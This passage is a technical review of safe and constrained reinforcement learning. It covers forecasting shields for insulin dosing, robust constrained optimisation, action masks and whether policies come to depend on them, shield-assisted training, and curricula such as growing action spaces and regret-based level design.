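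A bigger problem is that neither the main results nor the appendices include a policy trained without a cost limit. The study shows that safety learned on one patient does not carry over reliably to others, but it cannot show whether the constraints helped or made this worse. Unlike on the two routes, the reward and cost in this simulator mostly favour the same actions, because the reward already rises when forecast clinical risk falls and the cost uses the same risk formula. An unconstrained policy might therefore have done about as well, in which case most of the gap comes from training on a single patient.

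### A shield that forecasts

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield at test time, without retraining the policies. The shield relies mainly on a learned model that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. The model fits a weighted combination of basic glucose curves to the patient's recent history, so it can adjust to a new patient without further training.

The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the lowest and highest glucose that would follow. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or comes too close to 180, the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that action's probability. Even the smallest penalty makes the action about 150 times less likely relative to the alternatives. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and forces a rescue meal, whatever the forecast. When glucose is between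 60 and 80, the shield stops checking forecasts because small errors in that range cause it to overcorrect repeatedly.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL over the forecast period. Then a theorem guarantees that any action that passes the 80 mg/dL check keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least the same probability. Kwon and colleagues chose the 10-point margin as roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 on held-out days. But in a separate experiment on an unseen test set, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. The guarantee probably means little for those children, though the shield can still help them if it ranks the options correctly.

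For type 2 diabetes patients with a pump, the method raised time in range by 14 percentage points for PPO with a multiplier, to 93%, and by 13.5 points for CPO, to 95%. It did little for PCPO, because the method can only choose among actions to which the policy already assigns a reasonable probability.

For comparison, the team tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. If glucose is below 70, the shield blocks insulin and forces a meal. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it suspends insulin. If glucose is above 250, it forces a dose unless enough insulin is still active. These are the results for PPO with a multiplier, tested on new type 1 patients.

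| | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| Forecasting shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The fixed rules prevented most of the blood sugar lows but caused many more highs. Insulin and food take time to act, but the rules respond only to the present reading, its trend and the insulin still active. A forced dose can therefore overshoot and cause a low, which triggers a forced meal and then another high. The constraint replaced one kind of failure with another and left the patient worse off overall.

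The forecasting shield's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. In the main results, averaged over the three kinds of treatment, the shield improved CPO by 7.8 points and PPO with a multiplier by 8.9. In a later set of runs, in which the patients again followed every recommendation the simulator accepted, the gains were only 3.5 and 5.6, even though the team reported the shield strength that worked best. Kwon and colleagues also give no separate results for the shield on the training patients, so it may improve control in general rather than specifically repair the damage done by the shift.

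In the same later runs, time in range with PPO and the shield fell from 84% when patients accepted every recommendation to 81% when they accepted half. Forecasting also increased the running time to about 40 times what it was without a shield, although this is less of a problem for a policy that acts every five minutes than for a robot.

### Training for a set of environments

A test-time shield leaves the policy unchanged, but designers can also train the policy for the shift by requiring it to meet its limit in every environment in a chosen set. In the two-route example, if the set includes the doubled cost, the best policy takes the risky route one time in eight, and designers don't have to choose a margin separately.

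The Lagrangian method can be extended to changing environments by measuring the worst-case return and worst-case cost, then adjusting the multiplier as before. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that this extension can fail.

A Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, which means that with the right penalty weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. In the two-route example, that weight is 4. Each route is then worth 6 after the penalty, and the allowance of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives the constrained optimum of 7.

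The paper's counterexample has two states, A and B. Each step in A earns a reward of 1. Steps in B earn nothing, but the constraint requires the agent to spend some time there. From A the agent can stay or try to move to B, and an attempt fails with probability p. From B it always returns to A. The designer knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the reward is that attempts usually succeed, because the agent then spends less time in A, whereas the worst case for the constraint is that they usually fail.

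Let R be the total discounted reward and V the total discounted time in B, with a discount factor of 0.5. If p has a single known value, every policy satisfies R = 2 − V. This is a straight line, and duality holds. With separate worst cases, the relation becomes

R = (2 − V)/(1 + V), for V between 0 and 2/9

which is a curve that sags below the straight line between its two ends. Suppose the constraint requires V to be at least 0.1. The best single policy tries to move 42% of the time and earns 1.727. But no price will lead a learner to it. If each unit of V is worth less than about 2.45, the learner does best never to move. If it is worth more, the learner does best to try every time. At exactly 2.45 these two extremes tie, and everything in between is worse. One extreme breaks the constraint, and the other earns only 1.455.

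The paper's own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, does not use a multiplier. If the policy violates a constraint in the worst case, the method updates the policy to better satisfy that constraint. If all the constraints hold, it tries to increase the return and keeps the best policy found so far. In a grid world, it stayed within the safety limit under changed conditions where a method that ignored the uncertainty could violate it.

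Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, recovered duality by allowing mixtures, in which the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. They prove that duality then holds if some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. In the two-state example, an agent that never moves in 55% of episodes and always tries to in the other 45% just meets the requirement and earns 1.755. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy from the mixture may still break the constraint. In the example, more than half of the episodes include no visit to B. Such violations might be acceptable for an energy budget but are harder to accept for insulin doses.

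Their practical method covers one kind of uncertainty, in which the environment sends the agent to an arbitrary state with probability β at every step. If the worst such state is a dead end with no reward, the robust problem becomes an ordinary constrained problem with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − β), so the agent becomes robust by planning less far ahead.

One experiment trained three policies on a car-racing game with constraints on driving slowly and driving at the edge of the track. A discount factor of 0.95 gave the ordinary constrained method, and factors of 0.925 and 0.90 gave two levels of robustness. When the experimenters changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering, the policies with lower discount factors met the constraints under more of the changes. They also got more reward under some steering changes. All three policies were constrained, so the experiment doesn't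 compare constrained with unconstrained training.

For other kinds of uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm that improves a policy by picking the action that looks best in each state can solve the combined problem of robust and constrained learning in general. Standard algorithms work this way, and they can solve each problem separately.

### Estimating the new environment in use

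Training a policy for every environment in a set makes it cautious even in easy conditions. An agent that can work out which environment it is in may need less caution. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots for which the hidden conditions are gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. As in the diabetes shield, a learned model combines basic patterns of motion using weights fitted to recent experience. Both the policy and the shield use these weights.

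The shield does nothing if the robot is too far from any hazard to reach it in one step. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and subtracts a safety margin. It adjusts this margin based on its recent prediction errors, so that errors should exceed it only 2% of the time. The shield then picks at random among the safest actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the least dangerous one.

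A theorem shows that, in the long run, violations occur on at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ) of steps, where δ is the 2% error rate and ε̄ accounts for situations in which the shield finds no safe action. This limit is 2% if ε̄ is zero and about 7% if ε̄ is 5%. Better prediction cannot remove the ε̄ term, because sometimes every available action is dangerous.

During training, the hidden conditions varied between 0.3 and 1.7 on a common scale. In the tests, they went as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The full method, which combined the shield with a penalty on risky actions during training, achieved high return with few violations on the simulated driving tasks, even though the six rival methods received the true hidden conditions as inputs. Of these, CPO and Saute also kept violations low but lost much of their return. The shield without the training penalty did well,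 but somewhat less consistently. All six rivals were constrained methods, so this study also lacks an unconstrained policy for comparison.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) presents an algorithm that lets the policy change during deployment without breaking the safety limit while it adapts. In simulation, the algorithm samples many tasks and learns a good policy for each, plus one cautious policy that meets the limit with a margin ξ in all of them. In a new task, it starts with the cautious policy. It then uses the most promising of the other policies in a small share of episodes, and increases that share as the data confirm its predictions. If the rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions, it switches to another candidate.

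At first, with γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1 out of a possible 100, the algorithm uses the candidate in at most about one episode in 200. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture it uses meets the limit on average. The number of trials needed grows with 1/ξ², where ξ is the margin, so a cautious policy with half the margin requires about four times as many. They also prove that in the hardest cases no algorithm can do substantially better. In a grid world, their method stayed safe and learned faster than the constrained methods it was compared with.

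The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and a single policy is safe in all of them. In the two-route example, the cautious policy always takes the safe route and earns 6. If training had included worlds where the risky route costs 2, an agent that discovered it was in one could take that route on nearly one trip in eight and earn almost 6.5. If it found the cost unchanged, it could take the risky route on nearly one trip in four and earn almost 7, which a fixed margin would have prevented. But if the safe route itself now cost 0.3, the agent would have no safe policy to start from.

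## Does a policy learn the restriction or depend on it?

Sometimes the constraint itself changes between training and use. A simulator has access to the true state, so it can supply an oracle mask, which marks the actions that are possible or safe at every step. A real robot usually has no source for such a mask. A policy can do without the mask if it has learned when each action is appropriate, but it may fail if it has only learned to choose well among the actions the mask allows.

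### What a mask teaches

When a policy chooses from a finite set of actions, its network outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(logit). To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax.

Game-playing agents already used masks by 2020, usually with little explanation. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions whose logits all equal 1, so that each has probability 0.25. The agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the training algorithm changes the four logits in proportion to

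(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

The chosen action gains and the others lose. If a mask blocks the third action, the other three have probability 1/3 each, and the update becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The third logit does not change, so the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient is still correct for the masked policy, so the mask does not distort what the agent learns about the permitted actions.

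If the designer removes the mask after one such update with a step size of 1, the forbidden action has probability 0.23, while the two permitted actions whose logits fell have 0.16 each. The masked moves on the cliff grid came out ahead for the same reason. Further training makes this less dangerous if it makes one permitted action much more likely than the others. Once the first logit reaches 5 and those of the two permitted alternatives fall to −1, the forbidden action's probability without the mask is about 2%.

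In a neural network, a forbidden action's logit still changes during training because the same weights produce the logits in every state. For example, a mask might permit the action "open door" only beside a door. If opening doors earns reward, training raises the action's logit there. The mask blocks the action everywhere else, so no update lowers its logit in those states, and training does little to make the network distinguish them from states beside a door.

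### Switching the mask off

Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS, a simple strategy game. The agent earns 1 point when a worker collects a resource and another when the worker brings it home. To act, the agent first selects a square of the map. Normally only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random choice finds one 1 time in 8 on the smallest map and 1 time in 288 on the largest. The mask limited the choice to usable units and valid targets. An invalid choice wasted a turn but did no other harm.

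The table shows average scores after 500,000 training steps. The last column gives the best result from three sizes of penalty for invalid actions.

| Map | Masked in training and test | Masked in training only | No mask, no penalty | No mask, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

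The agents depended on the mask, especially on larger maps, but they kept some of what they had learned when it was removed. On the largest map, an agent without its mask selected an empty square about 150 times in a 200-step episode, so roughly one choice in four was usable, which is far better than one in 288.

However, the unconstrained agents in the fourth column are a weak baseline. On the larger maps they learned almost nothing within their training budget, so an agent trained with a mask could easily beat them even with the mask removed. A longer budget might have changed the comparison.

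Penalties worked only when they were small, and only on the smallest map. Agents penalized 0.01 per invalid action scored 40 there. With a penalty of 1, agents took almost no invalid actions, but they also did nothing useful and scored 0.

### How useful actions disappear without a mask

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor performance of an agent without a mask to shared weights. In its example, an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then use the action "descend", which does nothing in the corridor.

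The argument runs as follows.

1. In the corridor, "descend" wastes a turn. Its advantage A, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action, is therefore negative. Training lowers its logit there by an amount proportional to π · |A|, where π is the action's current probability.
2. The network computes the logit as φ(s) · w, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state s and w is a list of weights for the action. The update changes w, which the network uses in every state.
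3. At the staircase s*, which the agent has not yet reached, the logit therefore falls too. The drop per update is κ = η φ(s*) · E[π |A| φ(s)], where η is the step size and the average runs over the visited states. It is positive whenever the staircase's features overlap with the weighted average of the corridor's.
4. The changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero, so whatever "descend" loses, other actions gain.

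If all n actions start out equally likely, it follows that after T updates

π(descend | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

where K is the sum of all the drops κ so far. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023. By the time K reaches 5.4, it is at most about 0.0001, and the agent has still never stood on a staircase.

The decay is exponential in K, but K need not grow steadily with training. Each drop is proportional to the current probability of "descend" in the corridor, so the drops get smaller as the action becomes rarer. If the corridor and the staircase had identical features and a wasted turn always carried the same penalty, plain gradient steps would make the probability fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. This is much slower than exponential decay, but still bad for an agent that needs the action.

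An entropy bonus keeps the probability from falling below a minimum, which Zabounidis and colleagues give as exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. This minimum is too small to help much. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values they used for two of their three networks, and a largest reward of only 1, it equals exp(−10,000).

The theorem may also explain why large penalties did so much harm in μRTS. A penalty makes the advantage of an invalid action more negative, which makes every drop larger, including the drops in states where the action is valid.

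The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are typically valid at once. To descend, the player must stand on a ladder after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the policy's probability of descending when it was valid to do so fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With an oracle mask, the probability stayed at roughly 0.5 or above.

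Over a long run, though, the unmasked agents recovered, so the mask mainly saved time. After a billion steps, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version without lower floors, the same network scored slightly higher without a mask, 19.2 against 18.9. In a corridor task from MiniHack, another game, every method ended near the maximum, but the largest network needed 84% of its training to get there without a mask and 63% with one.

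### What happened when the oracle left

When Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the oracle mask with a predicted one, the masked agent's score on Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They take this as proof that the agent had not learned when its actions were valid. But an appendix attributes the collapse to the fact that the masked agent "lacks a classification head", the part of the network that predicts validity. This agent was never trained to make those predictions, and a mask from an untrained predictor would block actions more or less arbitrarily, which could make even a competent policy fail.

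The score looks more like the result of a broken test than of a poor policy. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing gets −0.9. All three networks scored −0.9, with almost no variation between training runs, but even a very poor policy should occasionally earn an achievement. In μRTS, where Huang and Ontañón actually ran the agents without a mask, the agents kept between 43% and 84% of their score.

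Measurements inside the network give better evidence of dependence. In the first 200 million steps, the masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where descending was impossible, and only the mask stopped the agent from trying. The network's features in states where "descend" was valid also had a correlation of about 0.8 with its features in states where it was invalid. Without the mask, an agent like this would waste a third to a half of its turns trying to descend. Its score would surely drop, but nobody has measured by how much.

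### Training the network to predict validity

As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues propose keeping the oracle mask during training while also teaching the network to predict which actions are valid. A small added output makes this prediction for each action from the shared features, and the oracle supplies the correct answers. To predict well, the network must learn features that distinguish a staircase from a corridor. When the oracle is no longer available, the predictions serve as the mask.

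When this training used a standard loss function that focuses on hard cases, the largest network scored 45.0 with the oracle mask but only 21.2 with its own predictions. This training did poorly because some mistakes matter far more than others. Wrongly ruling out an action that the policy would never choose has no effect, but wrongly ruling out "descend" on a staircase leaves the agent stuck. The improved version weights each action by how much the policy would change if the predictor got it wrong.

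These are the Craftax scores with the improved version.

| Network | Never masked | Masked, oracle in test | Masked and predicting, oracle in test | Masked and predicting, own mask in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Medium, with memory | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Large, with memory | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Learning to predict validity clearly helped the largest network even while the oracle was present (48.8 against 45.6), but made no clear difference to the other two. Once the oracle was removed, the two larger networks scored about the same as networks that never had a mask.

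The appendix also compares an agent trained with both the oracle mask and the prediction task to one trained with the prediction task alone. Both predicted validity with 99% accuracy and played equally well with predicted masks, so the network learned about validity from the correct answers in the prediction task, not from the restriction. This matches the sceptic's view of torque limits on walking robots, where much of the benefit seemed to come from the information in the constraint.

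With 43 actions, 99% accuracy still means about 0.4 errors per step on average, so the policy does well only if the errors fall on actions it doesn't need. The method also requires somebody to write down when each action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues did this by hand, copying the rules from the game's code.

### Restrictions the agent has never met

An agent can instead train freely and then have some of its actions blocked. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with an agent that crosses a square map by choosing an angle for each step. Obstacles rule out some angles. The agent's observations do not include the obstacles, so it can infer them only from the angles still allowed.

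The agents trained on an empty map and then faced 14 obstacles, which blocked about a third of the angles on average. Grams ran each method 240 times. DQN, which divides the angles into a finite list and learns a value for each, reached the goal in 97.5% of runs when a mask removed the blocked angles. The next best method used PPO and moved each blocked choice to the nearest allowed angle. It reached the goal in 48.8% of runs.

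DQN probably did well because it ranks all its options. If the mask removes the best angle, the agent takes the next best. The rival methods mostly learn one preferred angle per state, and the nearest permitted angle may be a bad one. Some of those agents went round in circles, because each corrected step brought them back to a place where they made the same choice again. (Grams's test of PPO with a finite list of angles could have shown whether the ranking was responsible. But that agent used settings tuned for a different method and reached the goal in only two-thirds of runs even on an empty map.)

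In a second experiment, the agents trained with four slowly moving obstacles. PPO with the nearest allowed angle now reached the goal among 14 obstacles in 95% of runs. A method that proposes one angle in each open gap and picks the most promising rose from 5.8% to 99.2%, while DQN stayed about the same, at 96.3%. Agents restricted only by collision penalties during training reached the goal in 6.7% of runs with PPO and 33.8% with TD3.

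This suggests that training under restrictions prepares an agent for new ones, though some of the improvement may come from extra practice. Grams also trained these agents for 800,000 steps, compared with 50,000 in the first experiment. In every successful case, the restriction was still in place during the test, so the agents had learned to work within limits that something else enforced.

### Useless actions and tempting ones

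Most of the actions that masks blocked in μRTS and Craftax were useless. For example, an agent that tries to descend where there is no staircase loses a turn. If training continues after the mask is removed, the agent will learn this and stop trying.

Removing a mask has quite different effects when the mask blocks actions that are harmful but rewarding. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a risky route with a reward of 10 and a safe one with a reward of 6. If a mask blocks the risky route throughout training, and the designer then removes the mask and freezes the policy, the agent will take the risky route with whatever probability that route's untrained logit gives. If the agent instead goes on learning from reward alone, it will discover that the risky route has the higher reward and switch to it. A Lagrangian method would have lowered the risky route's logit during training,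 so a frozen policy would go on avoiding that route, but further training on reward alone would undo this too.

The suppression theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that a forbidden action always earns less reward than some permitted one. When the forbidden action earns more, training without a mask makes it more likely, even in states the agent has not visited. A designer should therefore not expect an unmasked agent to learn to stay off the shortcut just because it learned to stop walking into walls.

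Real masks often mix the two kinds. The Craftax mask blocks crafting without materials, which is pointless, and walking into lava, which is dangerous though not especially tempting. Reward alone may not teach an agent to keep well away from lava. In a small grid world where the agent can slip, Pranger and Könighofer found that an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. Agents with a shield that kept them a minimum distance from the lava earned high rewards early on and rarely fell in.

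### Training behind a shield

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, it is unclear which action should get credit for the outcome, a problem that a mask does not create. For example, if a drone's policy proposes flying at a wall and the shield makes the drone brake instead, nothing bad happens, but the credit could go to either the proposed action or the braking.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, have to record the action the policy proposed. These algorithms therefore associate flying at the wall with the good outcome of braking. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' choices may record the executed action instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends always training the network that predicts future reward on the executed action. This avoids the false association,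 but the agent still never experiences what the unsafe action would have done.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shields to this field, described both the problem and a partial solution. If a blocked action is credited with the reward that followed, the agent never has to learn to avoid it. The algorithm can instead punish the agent for each blocked action, so it learns which actions are unsafe without carrying them out. The paper recommends keeping the shield after training in either case.

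Later experiments mostly confirm that training behind a shield without such feedback prepares an agent poorly for acting without the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that shielded agents learned faster and collected more reward during training. Once the shield was removed, however, agents that had trained without one collected clearly more reward and broke fewer safety rules than those that had trained behind a shield without feedback. Similarly, in ShieldNN's simulations, cars trained with the shield hit more pedestrians after it was removed than cars trained without it.

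How large does the penalty for corrections need to be? Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalized their drone in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The policy whose return collapsed without the shield had trained with a penalty weight of 1, but they also tried other weights.

| Weight of the charge | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
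| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a penalty weight of 10 or more, the drone earned about the same return without the shield as with it, so by that measure it no longer depended on the shield. But it had not fully learned the constraint. Every policy broke the limits when the shield was off, although those trained with higher weights did so less often. The drone had an incentive to break the limits because it earned reward for following a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the area in which it was allowed to fly.

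*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the most informative recent comparison, separates the effect of a shield from that of a penalty. The shield uses a control barrier function, which in the paper's navigation task is the distance h to the nearest obstacle or wall. It limits the agent's approach speed to αh, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, an agent half a metre away may approach at up to half a metre per second. When the policy proposes a faster approach, the shield removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways movement unchanged. A separate penalty reduces the policy's reward whenever its proposed action breaks this limit.

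They tested the trained policies in 1,000 random layouts, counting a run as a success if the agent reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Tested with shield | Tested without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the shield did worse when the shield was removed than the policy that never had one. Adding the penalty during training removed nearly all of this dependence. But the policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the one trained with both, so the shield contributed little to what the final policy had learned. The shield mainly reduced collisions during training and sped up learning.

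The agent with the low score of 51.4% did lose reward for collisions, but only 1 point for each. The penalty had a weight of 100 and applied well before any contact, so the penalized agents received information about danger much more often and had a stronger reason to avoid it.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with random disturbances to the agent's movement. When tested without a shield, the policy trained with both shield and penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, and the policy trained with the penalty alone succeeded in 87.6%. This is one of the few signs that shielding during training improves performance under disturbance once the shield is removed. Chance differences between 1,000 layouts would not easily produce a gap of 4 points, but differences between training runs could.

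On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, a policy trained with both additions climbed steps 30 centimetres high without a shield, while one trained without them caught its feet and stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet, which may explain part of the difference.

A policy can succeed without its shield, but it does not keep the shield's guarantee. *HULK* (2026), a method for humanoids that exert force on objects while moving, trains with a similar shield and a reward for needing fewer corrections, then removes both before use. The paper acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the guarantee. Even in training, the shield only approximated the ideal one. *Turning Safety into Competence* keeps its shield in use. If the shield cannot find a safe action close to the one proposed, it switches control to a separate fallback policy, so the task policy never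 has to learn how to get out of danger.

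## Do restricted curricula widen or narrow what a policy can do?

When a designer removes a mask or shield only after training, the policy has no time to adjust. A curriculum can lift its restriction earlier, so that the agent finishes training without it. Every policy is then feasible again, so the restriction can affect which policy the agent finds but not the best return it could reach. A restriction that stays in force may also rule out the best policy.

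Limits on actions also work differently from limits on tasks. An agent that cannot step backward can never follow a policy that reverses out of a dead end. An agent that practises only in small mazes could still learn any policy, but it gets the same reward for policies that do equally well in small mazes, even if one does better in large ones. Starting every episode close to the goal has a similar effect, because the agent gets no reward for knowing how to reach it from far away.

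### Starting with fewer actions

Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, trained agents that begin with a few coarse actions and gain finer ones as training goes on. Each set of actions contains the one before. A move from the smallest set is therefore legal in the larger sets too, and the same experience can train a separate estimate of future reward for every level at once. The estimates for a finer level build on those for the coarser one:

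Q₁(s, a) = Q₀(s, parent(a)) + Δ(s, a)

Here Q₀ and Q₁ are the estimated returns at the two levels, parent(a) is the coarse action that a refines, and Δ is a learned correction that starts small. If sending a whole army east has an estimated value of 0.6, the estimate for sending half of it east also starts at about 0.6 instead of at an arbitrary number.

In two simple control tasks, agents were rewarded for reaching a goal and penalized for the force they used. Agents limited to coarse actions reached the goal but used more force than necessary. Agents that had the finest actions from the start almost never found the goal and learned only to use less force. Agents that started with coarse actions and gained finer ones found the goal early, then learned to reach it more slowly and with less force.

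The harder test used battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 to 100 units on each side. Each unit can move or attack in eight directions, or stop, so it has 17 options, and an army of 80 units has 17⁸⁰ possible combinations of orders. At first, every unit had to follow the same order. Later, the algorithm split the army by position into two groups, then four, and gave each group its own order.

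In all five scenarios, this method beat training with one group throughout and training with four groups from the start. The single-group agents learned quickly but levelled off early, because one block of units cannot position itself well. The four-group agents explored poorly, especially when the enemy outnumbered them.

Farquhar and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Learning suffered most when they stopped adding the coarse estimates to the finer ones. When each level learned only from its own experience, results were slightly or considerably worse, depending on the scenario. Increasing the number of groups to eight slightly lowered final performance, so the best agents were still tightly restricted, with four groups and only 83,521 possible joint orders. The tests used the same scenarios as training, so they show better learning but not whether the tactics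 would work against an unfamiliar opponent.

### Removing actions for good

Designers of game-playing agents often remove actions they consider useless and never restore them. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this helps.

| Game | Actions removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, building marines | all that the task does not need | higher final score |
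| StarCraft II, gathering minerals and gas | all that the task does not need | much faster learning |
| StarCraft II, two simpler tasks | all that the task does not need | no benefit |
| Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game | stepping backward | faster learning |
| Doom, gathering medkits and fighting | some movement and turning | worse results |
| Atari, five games | buttons the game does not use | little difference on average |

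Stepping backward slows learning because an agent that explores at random keeps undoing its own steps forward. In Doom, the extra movements helped agents more than they slowed learning. In the Atari game Enduro, agents with every button did better than agents with the minimal set, even though the extra buttons gave them nothing new to do.

Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and restoring others once the agent can learn, which amounts to growing the action set by hand. Their evidence comes from learning curves in the training environment, which can't show how the agent would do on a new task that needs a removed action. Minecraft agents, for example, often train without the "sneak" action because they don't need it to make progress, but they would fail a new task that required it.

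### Why the choice of levels matters

Researchers call one particular maze or race track a level. If an agent always trains on the same ten mazes, it could learn a general method, such as keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, or it could recognise each maze from the first view and replay a memorised route. The memorised routes are shorter, so they earn more reward, but they are useless in an eleventh maze. When every episode uses a new maze, memorising routes no longer helps the agent earn reward.

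Variety alone may not be enough. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out that randomly scattered blocks rarely form walls, so an agent trained on random levels may never train on anything like a real maze. An adversary that builds levels to minimise the agent's reward does no better, because it can seal off the goal.

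Their alternative is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return:

regret(π, θ) = max over π* of U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where θ is the level and U is the return. Suppose the agent earns 0 in a sealed maze, 0.2 in a hard but solvable one and 0.9 in an empty room, while the best policies earn 0, 0.8 and 1. An adversary that minimises reward picks the sealed maze. One that maximises regret picks the hard maze, where the regret is 0.6.

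Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the difference between their returns to estimate how far the first falls short of it. The adversary, which designs the levels, gains most from those that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. If quick solutions earn more reward, it gains most from the easiest of these levels. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to make the levels harder.

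### What the regret guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret if two conditions hold. Training must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the adversary and the second agent must be playing the best joint strategy against the first agent.

A further theorem connects low regret with success. Suppose failure always earns 0 and success earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.4 on any level, while one that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.6 there. Minimising the worst regret will therefore select an always-successful policy if one exists. But if a slow success earned only 0.1, the reliable policy's regret could reach 0.9, and minimising the worst regret would no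 longer guarantee success.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stress in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only levels that the designer's generator can produce. If the generator only places blocks in a grid, for example, the guarantee does not extend to slippery floors.

Jiang and colleagues extend the theory to prioritised level replay (PLR), which generates levels at random, scores each by how much the agent might still learn from it, and replays the high-scoring ones. If a fraction p of training uses the levels with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p)B of the minimum, where B is the range of possible returns. With p = 0.5 this margin equals B, so the bound guarantees nothing.

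Robust PLR addresses this by restricting training further. The agent still plays the random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from the levels the algorithm selects for replay.

### Results on unseen mazes and tracks

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on mazes with up to 25 randomly or deliberately placed blocks, then tested them without further training on eight mazes of other designs. The table shows average returns after 250 million training steps for some of these eight mazes and for all eight together.

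| Test maze | Random levels | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Perfect Maze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all eight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These results measure return under distribution shift, and the baseline trained on the full range of random levels. Robust PLR did better than the baseline although it learned from only half of its own experience. When it trained for twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as PLR, its average rose to 0.7. Its agents had learned something close to the right-hand rule.

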